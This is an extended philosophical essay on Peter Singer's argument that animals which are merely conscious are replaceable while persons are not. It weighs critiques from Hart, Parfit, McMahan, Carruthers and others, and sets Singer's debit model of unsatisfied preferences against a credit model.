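# Peter Singer's debit model of preferences and whether persons can be replaced

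## What it means to say that a being can be replaced

In the ethics of killing, a being is replaceable if someone who kills it painlessly can make up for the killing by creating another being with a life at least as good. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer gave this idea its best-known form in *Practical Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1979 that has gone through three editions. He argued that some animals are replaceable but that persons, meaning beings aware of themselves as existing over time, are not. Delon (2016), in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, reports that most writers on the subject either accept replaceability for both persons and other animals or reject it for both.

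### From pigs to persons

The argument predates Singer. The British essayist Leslie Stephen made it in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896) while describing how species come to depend on one another through evolution. He gave the example of sheep, which people keep for mutton and which do well out of the arrangement. Against vegetarians, he wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon", because without that demand nobody would breed pigs. The pig dies early, but Stephen thought it "makes a good bargain of it", since it gets a good sty, plenty to eat and keepers who badly want it healthy.

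Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, quotes Stephen on the bacon, leaves out the bargain, and names the reasoning "the replaceability argument". The name fits Singer's version better than Stephen's, because only Singer's is about replacing one being with another. In Stephen's bargain, the same pig enjoys the sty and loses its later years. In Singer's version, the loss and the gain fall to different animals. Meat eaters cut short one pleasant life, but their custom also pays for the next animal, whose pleasant life makes up for what the first one lost. Delon separates the two readings because they need different support. The first needs an argument that a short happy life is better for the pig than no life at all, and the second needs an argument that a gain to the world at large can outweigh a harm to a particular animal.

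Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, called Stephen's reasoning "the logic of the larder". In 1914 he replied that nobody can compare existing with never existing. Someone already alive may be glad of it, but there is no one in "the abyss of the non-existent" for whom things could go well or badly. Salt added that Stephen's argument, if it worked, would apply to human beings too. Singer sided with Salt in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Delon recounts that Singer changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*, under the influence of Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose cases appear below.

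Even after that change, Singer thought the argument a poor defence of the meat most people eat. Factory-farmed animals' lives seem more of a burden to them than a benefit, so breeding more of them does not make up for killing others. And if creating happy animals is good, it is hard to see why we should create pigs rather than mice, since the planet could hold far more happy mice if there were no humans. If a meat eater answers that happy people are better than happy mice, the argument favours growing plant crops, which feed more people than livestock do except on land fit only for pasture.

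In a further reply, Singer imagines that parents can order a clone of each newborn child as a future organ donor. Technicians alter the clones as embryos so that their minds never develop past infancy, and the clones live contentedly until surgeons need their hearts. A modern Stephen could tell anyone who objected that no one has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clone. If the argument works for pigs, it also works for humans at a similar mental level, unless membership of the human species matters in itself, which Singer denies. Any protection a human being has against replacement must therefore come from some capacity that the pig or the clone lacks.

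### Persons and merely conscious beings

Singer (1979), in *Killing humans and killing animals*, picked out the capacity to see oneself as a distinct entity with a future. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) bases his use of the word "person" on this capacity. He follows the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times and places. A person in this sense need not be human. Singer classes newborn infants and some people with severe intellectual disabilities, along with many animals, as "merely conscious" beings rather than persons, because they feel pleasure and pain but do not see themselves as having a future.

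On Singer's account, beings that are conscious but not self-aware have no personal interest in going on living, though their pleasures and pains count as much as anyone's. Such a being falls asleep with no expectations for the next day and wakes with no awareness of having existed before. From its own point of view, being killed painlessly and replaced by a similar animal is no different from falling asleep and waking up.

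The line between the two groups is less clear than their labels suggest. The philosopher Lori Gruen objected that a cow walking towards better grass already has an interest that death on the way would frustrate. Singer partly conceded the point in an online exchange, King and Singer's *Comments on: Taking Life: Animals* (2011). He now held that the ability to anticipate the future comes in degrees, and that killing a being that can anticipate only the near future is wrong, though less seriously wrong than killing one that can anticipate the future far ahead and clearly. The cases that matter for persons are well up that scale, so the unclear line does not affect them much.

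### Whose good counts

Singer worked within utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best results for everyone it affects. Hedonistic (or classical) utilitarians judge results by the amount of happiness, after subtracting suffering. Preference utilitarians judge them by whether beings get what they want, so they think an action that goes against any being's preference is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh it. Singer learned preference utilitarianism from his Oxford teacher R. M. Hare and held it through all three editions of *Practical Ethics*, although by the third edition he no longer thought that only preferences mattered. Allegri (2025) notes in *Peter Singer's Animal Ethics* that the preferences Singer had in mind are those we would have if we were fully informed, calm and thinking clearly.

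A separate disagreement concerns whose good goes into the sum. On the *total view* we should make the overall amount of good as large as possible, and it makes no difference whether we do so by improving lives or by adding them. On the *prior existence view* we should consider only those who exist already or who will exist whatever we choose. (Future generations can therefore count. Beings whose existence hangs on the decision itself do not.)

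Singer illustrates the difference between the total view and the prior existence view with a couple deciding whether to have children. Children would bring them joy, but they would give up some years of career and backcountry hiking. These gains and losses balance, as do the effects on other people. The children would probably have enjoyable lives. On the total view, this is a significant reason to have them, though Singer doubts that many couples would think so. On the prior existence view, it is no reason at all, which is closer to what most people believe.

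The total view also led to the image of sentient beings as receptacles. If a life is valuable only because of the pleasure it contains, then a being is like a jar, and a broken jar is no loss if someone pours all its contents into another. Opponents of utilitarianism, notably the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan, have used the image against it. Singer warns against taking the image too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from the being that feels it. This is correct, but it does not block the argument, because a pleasure may need some conscious being to feel it without needing any particular one.

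### The standard replacement case

One case can test all of these views. Someone kills a person painlessly in her sleep. No one ever notices, and the death has no effect on anybody else. The killing allows a successor to exist who could not have existed otherwise, and whose life will be at least as good as the rest of hers would have been.

*Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (McMahan 2025) compares the good in the successor's life with the good in the *remaining* life of the one who dies. If the victim's remaining happiness is *a*, the happiness of the successor's whole life is *b*, and everyone else's happiness is *h*, with suffering already subtracted from each, then sparing the victim gives a total of *h* + *a* and replacing her gives *h* + *b*. A hedonistic utilitarian who takes the total view compares only these two sums. Singer's statement of classical utilitarianism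 in *Practical Ethics* includes the rule that if two actions would produce equally great happiness, either is right. The killing is therefore permissible if *b* equals *a* and obligatory if *b* is greater.

The successor can be less happy than the victim would have been and still make up for the lost happiness. Suppose the victim is forty and would have lived happily to eighty, while the successor will live from birth to eighty. Then *a* is forty happy years and *b* is eighty, so the successor could be half as happy each year without the total falling.

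This calculation works the same way whether the victim is a pig or a person. A person's life may hold more happiness than a pig's, which makes *a* larger and a good enough successor harder to find, but persons get no other protection from it. Hedonists have one further reason to treat the killing of persons as especially serious, which is that persons know they can die and grow anxious for themselves if they hear of murders. But this reason is indirect. It concerns the effects on other people, which the standard case excludes, and Singer concedes that it does not apply when a killing is completely secret.

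Singer does not conclude that anyone should kill people in secret. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the everyday level, people do better to follow well-tried rules, such as respecting the lives of those who want to live, because in real situations they are hurried or self-interested and bad at predicting consequences. At the critical level, philosophers examine the rules themselves and can consider unusual cases in which all the facts are stipulated. The standard replacement case belongs to the critical level. A utilitarian can give good practical reasons for never carrying out such a killing, but must still say whether it would be wrong if the facts were exactly as described.

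The prior existence view gives the opposite answer. The successor exists only because of the killing, so *b* does not count and nothing offsets the loss of *a*. This holds for the pig as much as for the person, provided that the pig's life was pleasant. A hedonist therefore gets the same verdict for both on either view, and cannot reach Singer's position that the pig is replaceable and the person is not. In the first edition, Singer tentatively suggested using the total view for merely conscious beings and the prior existence view for persons. He withdrew the suggestion in the second edition, where he held that preference utilitarianism separates the two groups sharply enough for one version of the theory to cover both.

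### Why Singer would not rest on the prior existence view

The prior existence view would have been the simplest way to protect persons, and Singer defended it in a 1976 paper, but Parfit persuaded him to abandon it in a reply. One difficulty concerns a couple who know that any child they conceive now will have a genetic defect and die in misery before the age of two. Almost everyone thinks they should not conceive. Yet if the pleasure a possible child would feel is no reason to create it, the pain it would feel seems to be no reason not to. The best answer Singer can find for the view is that conceiving the child is not wrong in itself, but that once the child exists the parents should end its life. He calls this paradoxical. The problem is worse where the law forbids euthanasia, because the parents could then foresee that the child would suffer without relief and still do nothing wrong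 by conceiving it.

Parfit's case of the two women raises the same problem without any miserable lives. One woman is three months pregnant, and her doctor tells her that the fetus has a defect that will make the child's life significantly worse, though still well worth living. A pill without side effects will cure it. The other woman is about to stop using contraception, but she has a temporary condition. If she conceives within the next three months, her child will have the same defect, and in her case no treatment can cure it. If she waits three months, her child will be healthy. Suppose the first woman does not take the pill and the second does not wait. Most people would say that both acted wrongly, and Singer thinks their actions were equally wrong. The first woman's child can complain that she could have had a better life, but the second woman's child cannot, because if her mother had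 waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced someone else. If the second woman did wrong, the wrong must have something to do with the healthier child who was never conceived, and on the prior existence view that child does not count.

Singer makes the same argument about climate change, adapting a case that Parfit called Depletion. Rich countries can keep burning cheap fuel, a policy he calls Business As Usual, or change quickly to a life with less travel and less meat, which he calls Sustainability. Business As Usual is slightly better for people now living, their children and perhaps their grandchildren. It is much worse for people over several later centuries, although their lives remain worth living. The choice also affects where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. By the twenty-third century the two policies will have produced different populations.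 Singer imagines leaving those later people a document explaining that they would not have been better off under Sustainability, because they would not have been born. Business As Usual is best for everyone who will exist under either policy, so the prior existence view gives no reason to object to it. Singer thinks choosing Business As Usual is plainly wrong, and concludes that we have to compare the lives people will lead with the lives that other people might have led in their place.

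He took this to be a step towards replaceability, and McMahan objects to that step. Each of the two women will have one child whatever she does, so each faces what Parfit called a Same Number Choice. Replacement is a Different Number Choice, because the alternative to creating the successor is to create no one. Parfit thought that the reason to have a child who will live to eighty, instead of a different child who will live to sixty, is as strong as the reason to save a sixty-year-old who will then live to eighty. Twenty years are at stake in each case. McMahan's parallel for different numbers is a choice between saving a twenty-year-old who will live to eighty and creating someone who will live to sixty. Sixty years are at stake either way, but hardly anyone would think the two reasons equally strong. Parfit never claimed that they were. In his later paper *Future People, the Non-Identity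 Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, he wrote that the different-number cases "raise the hardest questions".

McMahan's objection seems right, and it applies to pigs as well as persons. The climate case is messier because two such different policies are unlikely to produce equal populations, but Singer's argument there is also about whether future lives will be better or worse, and it gives no reason to add extra ones. Still, the objection only partly weakens Singer's case. McMahan allows that the case of the two women still counts against the prior existence view, so Singer could not go back to it. Singer also had another argument, which does compare creating someone with creating no one. He asked why, if it is bad to create a miserable being, it is not good to create a happy one. McMahan himself believes there is a moral reason to create a happy being, though a weaker one than the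 reason to benefit a being who already exists.

### The texts

Singer's position changed from book to book, so it matters which one a critic has in view.

- *Practical Ethics*, first edition (1979; the copyright page of the third edition gives 1980). Singer claims that merely conscious beings are replaceable and persons are not.
- *Practical Ethics*, second edition (1993). He relies on preference utilitarianism alone, and answers the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with a moral ledger in which unsatisfied preferences are debits.
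- *Practical Ethics*, third edition (2011). He keeps the ledger and adds value that does not depend on preferences. Singer's preface names the passages on replacement among those that left him in "the greatest philosophical uncertainty".
- *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. Singer has by now become a hedonistic utilitarian. Delon counts the book among those that accept replaceability for persons, while McMahan finds its few pages on the question inconclusive.

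## Why the wish to go on living is said to protect persons

Singer's case for treating persons differently from pigs rests on what persons want. The argument in *Practical Ethics* has four premises:

1. Persons have preferences about their own futures, usually including a preference for going on living.
2. Killing a person thwarts those preferences.
3. Thwarting a preference is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh it.
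4. The birth of a successor satisfies none of the preferences that the killing thwarted.

The first three imply that killing a person is wrong, other things being equal. The fourth is meant to show that creating a successor does not make up for the killing. Singer writes that when a person who wants to live dies, "the birth of another is insufficient compensation".

Singer supports this with a test in which the person making a moral judgement imagines being each individual it affects. When he imagines being a self-conscious being, he finds desires that extend beyond the next sleep, such as the desire to finish his studies, have children or simply stay alive. When he imagines being a merely conscious one, he finds only desires for immediate pleasure or relief from pain, so he compares its death to falling asleep.

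The test shows what each being wants, but not whether anything else can make death bad for it. David Sztybel raised that question in a comment on Singer's chapter. He argued that a longer happy life can be in an animal's interests even if the animal never thinks about it, just as an anaesthetic before surgery is in the interests of a dog that does not understand anaesthetics. Death takes that life away permanently, whereas sleep interrupts it for a few hours. Singer replied that he was not sure such a being has any interest in continued life that a merely possible being does not also have in coming into existence. His reason was that the animal lacks the mental continuity to recognise itself as the being that existed an hour ago. That is a claim about how the parts of a life are connected, which the argument about preferences cannot establish.

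### Frustration that nobody feels

The victim in the standard replacement case dies in her sleep and never learns that her plans will not be fulfilled. If thwarting a preference means making its owner feel disappointed, the second premise is false of the killing Singer most needs to condemn.

Peter Carruthers presses this point in *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue*. He distinguishes the *objective* satisfaction of a desire, which occurs when the desired thing happens, from its *subjective* satisfaction, which occurs when the person comes to believe that it has happened. He accepts that people want the real thing and not just the belief, but he denies that objective frustration is a harm in itself. In his example, Kurt wants his wife Philippa to be faithful, but she has an affair that he never discovers and that changes nothing between them. Carruthers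 thinks that Kurt is not harmed, and that we are inclined to say otherwise because Philippa has risked his happiness and wronged him.

Carruthers's next case removes both the risk and the wrong. Astrid, a rich woman tired of life on Earth, leaves the solar system for ever in a rocket without a radio. She has put up a statue of her late husband and dearly wants it to outlast her, but lightning destroys it within months. Carruthers thinks this clearly does not harm her, and that rebuilding the statue would not benefit her either. He also imagines a town whose inhabitants in 1900 wanted their founder's statue to stand for as long as the town did. They are all dead, and the smaller population of today finds the statue ugly. If frustrated wishes count even when nobody feels the frustration, the wishes of the dead could outweigh those of the living.

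Carruthers concludes that death harms its victims only by preventing satisfactions they would have enjoyed. Pigs can lose such satisfactions too, so if he is right, the argument from future-directed preferences gives persons no special protection.

McMahan takes the opposite view in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, a 1992 conference paper. On his view, an unsatisfied desire can be bad for its owner whether or not she is aware of it, and he notes that insights of this sort led many theorists to abandon hedonism for preference-based theories. A preference utilitarian should probably side with McMahan, since a theory that counts only felt satisfactions is hard to tell apart from hedonism. Also, Carruthers's clearest examples, the founder's statue and Astrid's, fall outside McMahan's version of the view, which covers only desires about how one's own life should go. The wish to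 finish one's studies does concern one's own life. So, more or less, does Kurt's wish for a faithful wife, and Carruthers admits to "a certain pull" towards saying that Kurt was harmed. But Singer's rule against thwarting preferences is not restricted to desires about one's own life. He would have to add that restriction or let the wishes of the dead count for something.

### Which desires death thwarts

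An argument in the spirit of the Greek philosopher Epicurus raises another doubt about the second premise. Death ends a person's desires along with the person, and a desire that no longer exists cannot go unsatisfied. McMahan answers with a distinction that the British philosopher Bernard Williams drew in his essay *The Makropulos Case*.

Williams called a desire *conditional* if it gives its owner no reason to go on living. The desire to scratch an itch is conditional, because we don't care whether we scratch the itch or it goes away. A *categorical* desire gives its owner a reason to go on living, namely to see it satisfied. Singer's examples, the desires to finish one's studies and to have children, would normally be categorical.

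Besides being satisfied or frustrated, McMahan points out, a desire can simply disappear. With a conditional desire, this is as good as satisfaction. With a categorical one it is not. Suppose a head injury wipes out a student's ambition to become a doctor, and she lives on without it. She feels no frustration, but she has not got what she wanted. If the loss of such a desire is bad when its owner survives, McMahan argues, it should also be bad when she dies with it. (He makes an exception for desires that people would rather be without.)

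A person who dies thirsty and ambitious therefore leaves two desires unsatisfied, but only the ambition helps to explain why her death is bad. Her thirst helps to explain this only if she needs the water to do something else she cares about. Some desires belong to neither of Williams's groups, such as McMahan's example of wanting justice in El Salvador when one can do nothing to bring it about. A person can want this whether or not she will be alive to see it, so it gives her no reason to stay alive, and her death does not thwart it. The second premise is thus most plausible as the claim that killing leaves a person's categorical desires about her own life unsatisfied.

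Some of the desires a person has when killed would have gone unsatisfied anyway. Suzanne Uniacke bases an objection on this in *A Critique of the Preference Utilitarian Objection to Killing People* (2002), and Zuolo (2016) quotes its central step in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* The step is that if killing is bad because it prevents preferences from being fulfilled, then the strength of a preference counts against extinguishing it only if that preference would otherwise have been fulfilled.

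Suppose a woman has a mild wish to see the sea next summer, and will see it if she lives, while a man has an overwhelming wish to be a concert pianist but will never become one. Killing the woman destroys a small future good, but killing the man destroys none as far as his ambition is concerned. It even spares him the bad of failing, which is greater the more he wants to succeed. Yet one would expect Singer's argument to make a killing worse the more the victim hopes for. McMahan had made a related point ten years earlier, writing that when someone dies whose desires were never going to be satisfied, the misfortune lies less in the death than in the circumstances that left those desires with no prospect of satisfaction.

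Singer has a partial answer. His argument centres on the preference for life itself, and for most victims that preference would have been satisfied for years if nobody had killed them, so Uniacke's condition is met. The condition is harder to meet for someone who wants decades more but will die of an illness next week, and nobody who wants to live for ever will get their wish. For these people, a preference utilitarian would do better to speak of a preference for more life over less. Killing them still goes against that preference, though it may deprive a dying person of only a few days.

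Singer might also say that killing the would-be pianist is wrong because it goes against what the man wants, whatever would have happened otherwise. But utilitarians judge actions by their results, and the result for his ambition is no worse than if he had lived, so this reply would turn the argument into a rule about how we may treat people. Uniacke's objection therefore does not defeat the second premise, but it makes a person's protection depend on her prospects as well as her wishes.

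### People who are not thinking about the future

Nobody spends much of the day wanting not to die, and someone in a dreamless sleep wants nothing at that moment. Carruthers observes that a utilitarian who counted only active preferences would have to say that we must feed a hungry dog but may kill it once it has eaten and fallen asleep. The same reasoning would also permit killing people in their sleep.

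Singer avoids this result for persons because the desires he has in mind last through sleep. A student who wants a degree still wants it while she is asleep, just as she still knows the alphabet. Infants want immediate things, such as being held, and these desires presumably do not last through sleep. McMahan points out that if death were bad only because of the desires it cuts off, it could be bad for an infant who is awake but not for one who is asleep. He calls this absurd, and it is one of his reasons for thinking that desires cannot fully explain why death is bad.

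People who never think about death can still have a reason to avoid it. Williams wrote that "wanting something itself gives one a reason for avoiding death", because the dead cannot get what they wanted for themselves. A carpenter absorbed in building a boat therefore has a stake in staying alive, even if she has never thought about death.

Carruthers describes a harder case, David, who suffers short bouts of depression in which nothing seems worthwhile. Today he has no desire to go on living, but by tomorrow he will be his usual self. If only present desires count, there is no direct objection to killing him today, or to offering free sterilisation to teenagers who sincerely say they will never want children. Carruthers concludes that a preference utilitarian must count future desires as well. But pigs will also have future desires if nobody kills them. The only special objection to killing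 a person would then be that she has one more desire, the desire to live, which David lacks today.

Singer can answer the case of David by appealing to the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and thinking calmly. Depression distorts David's thinking, and with a clear head he would want to live. This reply is reasonable, but it does not cover everyone. A teenager may know that he will one day care about the things middle-aged people care about, and still feel nothing for them now. McMahan thinks the loss of such goods may be most of what makes an early death bad. He also mentions people who agree to have a child only to please their partner, and then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything they had built their lives around.

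Singer could try to include these goods by counting desires that have not yet formed, but this would create a worse problem. McMahan argues that if it is bad to prevent desires from forming and being satisfied, then failing to create a person will normally be worse in this respect than the death of someone who already exists. A successor's unformed desires would count in the same way as the victim's. Singer could exclude them by counting only the future desires of individuals who already exist, but that would bring back something close to the prior existence view, which he had given up.

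Singer does better to appeal only to what persons want now, or would want on calm reflection, and to count the rest of what they lose by dying separately, as lost happiness. He could have done this from the start, since he held in 1979 that a happy life is good in itself. But a successor's happiness can make up for the happiness the victim loses. Only what the victim already cared about makes her irreplaceable, and for a teenager with few plans, that may not be much beyond a general wish to stay alive.

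McMahan gives some support to the idea that thwarting a desire matters in its own right. He compares two people who die young and lose equally good futures. One had strongly wanted what her future held, while the other did not yet care about much of it. He thinks the first suffers the greater loss, even if their lives would have been equally unified psychologically. This seems right, but McMahan concludes only that desire adds something to the badness of death. Singer needs the stronger claim that desire explains why persons are irreplaceable and pigs are not.

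### The cow on its way to better grass

If the carpenter's boat gives her an interest in staying alive that she has never thought about, it is hard to deny the same interest to an animal on its way somewhere, such as Gruen's cow. Gruen argued that any interest that lasts over time brings with it an interest in living, because the animal has to be alive for the interest to be satisfied. The animal does not need any idea of life or death. She observed that hens gather materials for a nest and choose some companions over others, and that a puppy or an infant wants someone to cuddle it. She concluded that killing and replacing animals is a problem even on the pasture-based farms that some food writers recommend.

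Singer had already moved some way towards her view in the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, where he discussed studies of scrub jays that seem to look ahead. But if awareness of the future comes in degrees, as he conceded, and the wrongness of killing depends on it, replaceability should presumably come in degrees too. A second cow would make up for most of what is lost when the first one dies, but not for the walk to the better grass that the first cow was looking forward to. Singer does not say how to measure these degrees.

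He could have conceded less by using Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. A cow's desire for better grass looks conditional. If she stopped being hungry halfway across the field, she would be no worse off for never arriving. By this standard, her desire gives her no reason to stay alive and no protection against replacement, even though it is about the future. The distinction would not restore a sharp line, however, because McMahan allows that infants and animals may have a few categorical desires for things close at hand. Persons differ in having many more of these desires, which reach much further ahead.

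Michael Lockwood applied Singer's argument to dogs in *Singer on Killing and the Preference for Life* (1979), a reply to Singer's article in the same volume of the journal *Inquiry*. He imagined families who enjoy having a puppy but lose interest as it grows up, and who have nowhere to leave it when they go on holiday. A company called Disposapup takes the dogs back, kills them painlessly and supplies new ones on demand. If dogs have no preference for continued life and each has a pleasant life, Singer's argument gives no reason to object.

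Most people would still object. In the 2011 exchange, Singer stressed that he was not denying that dogs have future-directed preferences, and if they do, Lockwood's example would not work for dogs. But the company could switch to another appealing animal that lives entirely in the present. Anyone who still thinks the business is wrong must have a reason that does not depend on thwarted preferences.

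### Preferences on the other side

The third premise allows contrary preferences to outweigh the victim's. R. G. Frey, another philosopher who commented on Singer's chapter, asked what happens if millions of people come to want somebody dead. Their preferences would seem to outweigh the victim's wish to live even if nobody replaced the victim. Zuolo similarly objects that Singer cannot rule out cases in which one person's stronger preferences can be satisfied only by killing another.

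Singer accepted that at the most fundamental level every desire counts, including the sadist's desire to torture. But victims suffer far more from torture than sadists would from going without it, so he argued that we do best to make torture a crime and give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions. This is a good defence of laws against torture, but it helps less with a painless killing in secret, where the victim does not suffer and only the strength of her wish to live weighs against what others want. On this argument, her wish is a strong reason against killing her, but enough opposing preferences could in principle outweigh it.

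In the standard replacement case, killing a person affects no one else who already exists, so only the successor's preferences could count against hers. According to the fourth premise, the successor's birth satisfies none of the preferences that the killing thwarted, and this is plainly true of the most important ones. If a scientist wants someone to cure a disease, a successor might fulfil that wish after her death, but no one else can fulfil her wish to cure it herself or her wish to go on living.

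But this shows only that a successor cannot undo what the killing did. The successor will also have preferences, perhaps stronger ones, and may satisfy more of them than the victim would have. The third premise does not require the preferences that outweigh the victim's to exist already when she dies. H. L. A. Hart noticed this gap in his review of the first edition. To close it, Singer had to say what, if anything, is gained by creating a new preference and then satisfying it.

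## The ledger: unsatisfied preferences as debits

Hart reviewed *Practical Ethics* in *The New York Review of Books* in May 1980, under the title "Death and Utility". He argued that a utilitarian cannot protect persons simply by switching from happiness to preferences. Both kinds of utilitarian maximise a total, so a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. Singer already allowed that other people's preferences could outweigh someone's desire to live. If so, Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?"

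Singer first replied to Hart in a letter to the same magazine that August, and again in the second edition of his book in 1993. By then the answer mattered more because, as Persson (1995) notes in *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable*, preference utilitarianism now had to distinguish persons from other animals without the prior existence view.

### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

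Although Singer accepts that preference utilitarianism is a maximising theory, he denies that this settles how to count new preferences. Satisfying a preference someone already has is good, but creating a preference and then satisfying it is a "package deal", and the value of the whole package is a separate question.

Singer imagines himself in the position of the person concerned. If he has an unsatisfied preference, he wants it satisfied, other things being equal, because having a preference just means wanting it satisfied. But if someone offers him a new preference together with its satisfaction, he may accept or refuse, depending on what the preference is.

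People sometimes create a desire on purpose, as when they take a walk to work up an appetite for a good dinner or take supposed aphrodisiacs when they expect to have sex. Singer thinks they do this because satisfying the desire will be very pleasurable and most people already prefer more pleasure to less, so the new desire is a means to something they wanted anyway. By contrast, nobody makes themselves thirsty just because there will be plenty of water to drink. He concludes that creating and satisfying a preference is neither good nor bad in itself, and that we welcome it only when the experience as a whole serves other, long-standing preferences.

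This covers new desires in people who already exist, whereas Hart asked about new people. The diner has a standing wish for pleasure that makes an appetite worth having, but a successor who does not yet exist has no standing wishes at all. Singer takes up this difference in a reply to Hare, who had argued that since he enjoyed his life and was glad that his parents had not aborted him, there was a reason, other things being equal, not to abort a fetus that would grow into someone who enjoyed being alive. Singer answers that imagining oneself as an existing person is not like imagining oneself as someone who may never exist. If a person is thirsty, we have a reason to give her water. It does not follow that we have a reason to make people thirsty and then offer them water, and in the same way it is no reason to create people that they will be able to satisfy most of their preferences. (Existing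 people may still have reasons of their own. A couple who long for a child have a preference that a child would satisfy.)

The examples of dinner and thirst are weak because they also differ in pleasantness. An appetite before a good meal is enjoyable and thirst is not, so someone who cared only about pleasure would make the same choices. A better test would use a desire that produces no feeling, either while it lasts or when it is satisfied. For example, a pill might make people want the number of pebbles on a certain beach to be even, when it already is. Anyone who took the pill would gain one satisfied preference. Hardly anyone would see a reason to take it, and discomfort cannot explain this, because the desire causes none.

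Pebbles are an easy case, however, because nobody's life is about them. McMahan objects that thirst is usually what Williams called a conditional desire. He accepts Singer's account of conditional desires but rejects it for categorical ones, which give people a reason to go on living. He points out that we satisfy categorical desires all the time, so a life can keep going well only if we also develop new ones. A retired engineer who discovers a passion for the cello and learns to play it well seems better off than if she had never wanted to play.

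Singer could reply that the engineer already wanted a good life, and that the cello serves this wish as the walk serves the dinner. McMahan anticipates this reply and says that on a purely preference-based theory, a good life can only consist in satisfying particular desires, such as the desire to play the cello. If satisfying a new desire of this kind adds nothing, and acquiring it risks frustration, there is no reason to want more of them. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1930 that people who can gratify every whim without effort are often unhappy, because going without some of the things one wants is an essential part of happiness.

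Russell's remark is a weaker objection to Singer than McMahan thinks. Singer can agree that striving makes people happy and that they already prefer to be happy, so playing the cello is worthwhile as a source of enjoyment. But this reply fails if playing well matters to the engineer for reasons other than enjoyment, as many of the things people live for matter to them. Singer's examples therefore make a good case about thirst and pebbles, but a much weaker one about the projects that give persons their strongest reasons to stay alive.

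### Two ways of scoring a preference

Singer presents his conclusion as a moral ledger. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying the preference merely cancels that debit. In *Empty Universe*, the philosopher Jean Kazez (2011) gives the example that making someone want marshmallows is bad, but whoever did it can cancel the bad by feeding her some.

The model is easier to compare with its rival in numbers, although the notation is not Singer's. Let *w* stand for the strength of a preference. The debit model and the credit model then give these scores:

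| Outcome | Debit model | Credit model |
|---|---|---|
| The preference never exists | 0 | 0 |
| It exists and is satisfied | 0 | +*w* |
| It exists and is frustrated | −*w* | −*w* |

On both models, satisfying an existing preference is good. It raises the score from −*w* to 0 on the debit model, and from −*w* to +*w* on the credit model. The models differ on whether having a satisfied preference is better than having no preference.

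The debit and credit models agree on most everyday decisions, such as whether a family should holiday by the sea or in the mountains. If *S* is the total strength of the satisfied preferences and *F* is the total strength of the frustrated ones, the debit model gives a score of −*F* and the credit model gives *S* − *F*. When a decision affects only which preferences people satisfy, and not which preferences they have, *S* + *F* is a fixed number, *W*, and the credit score equals *W* − 2*F*. Both scores rise as *F* falls, so the two models rank the options in the same order.

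The two models can rank options differently when a decision changes which preferences exist, such as when someone conceives a child or kills one person to make room for another. Suppose the victim's wish to live has a strength of 10 and would have been satisfied, and that the successor's satisfied preferences add up to *x*. Leaving everything else aside, sparing the victim scores +10 on the credit model and replacing her scores *x* − 10, so replacement is at least as good once *x* reaches 20. On the debit model, sparing her scores 0 and replacing her scores −10, however large *x* is. Hart had assumed the credit model without arguing for it. Singer answers that satisfying a new preference adds nothing positive that could offset the frustration of the old one.

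Entries in an account book have dates, but the table gives only final scores, so it ignores how long a preference goes unsatisfied. Someone who waits forty years for something and someone who waits forty seconds both score 0 if they get it in the end. Singer's statement that satisfaction "merely cancels out" the debit suggests he would accept this. If he wanted the waiting to count, the debit would have to grow with time, and even people who eventually got everything they wanted would be left with a negative balance.

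A more important question is what happens to a debit when the person dies. McMahan mentions the possibility that someone who stops having a frustrated desire is no longer deprived of anything. If that cancelled the debit, killing people would clear their debits, and the model would support the very thing Singer introduced it to condemn. He therefore has to say that the debit remains after death. This is hard to believe about thirst, which is no longer a problem for anyone once the thirsty person is dead, but more believable about an ambition such as becoming a doctor. The model therefore relies on Williams's distinction, which Singer does not build into it, to separate debits that lapse at death from those that do not.

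### Miserable children and happy children

Singer's main evidence for the debit model is a pair of common beliefs about having children. Most of us think it wrong to conceive a child who will die in misery within a year or two. But we do not think it good, let alone obligatory, to conceive a child just because it will probably be happy. Philosophers often call this the procreation asymmetry. Neither the total view nor the prior existence view accounts for both beliefs.

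On the debit model, creating a miserable child is bad and creating a happy child is neutral. Suppose that each child will have preferences with a total strength of 100, and that the miserable child will satisfy 10 of this and the happy child all of it. The miserable child's balance is then −90 and the happy child's is 0. On the credit model, the balances are −80 and +100, so creating the miserable child is still bad, but creating the happy child is good, and couples need some excuse for not doing it.

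A critic could object that the debit model explains one asymmetry by assuming another. It explains why a child's future misery should count against creating it, while its future happiness does not count in favour, by saying that frustrated preferences count against and satisfied ones do not count in favour. This objection would be fair if the procreation asymmetry were the model's only support. But Singer arrived at the model by considering thirst, where no one is deciding whether to create anybody, so the explanation is as good as the case about thirst.

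It also works perfectly only for a child who satisfies every preference. Since no one does, the ledger seems to imply that it would have been better if none of us had been born, a result Singer pointed out in both editions.

The miserable child dies before it becomes a person in Singer's sense, so its debits must come from immediate wants, such as wanting a pain to stop. Pigs have such wants too, so a farmer who neglects them creates debits. But a farmer who painlessly kills a contented pig with no wishes about the future leaves no debit, and a contented new pig would add nothing to the ledger. As far as preferences go, the farmer therefore has no need to replace the pig. McMahan likewise points out that pure preference utilitarianism contains no objection to killing merely conscious beings, which he finds highly implausible. To say that a pig is *replaceable*, and not simply that anyone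 may kill it, Singer needs some good that is lost with the first pig and restored with the second, and satisfied preferences cannot be that good if they score zero.

Singer also uses the ledger to explain why Parfit's two women act wrongly and why Business As Usual is wrong. In each case, someone needlessly creates lives with larger negative balances than lives they could have created instead. If the healthy child's balance would be −10 and the other child's −30, each woman adds 20 more to the debits than she had to, although neither thwarts anything anyone wanted at the time.

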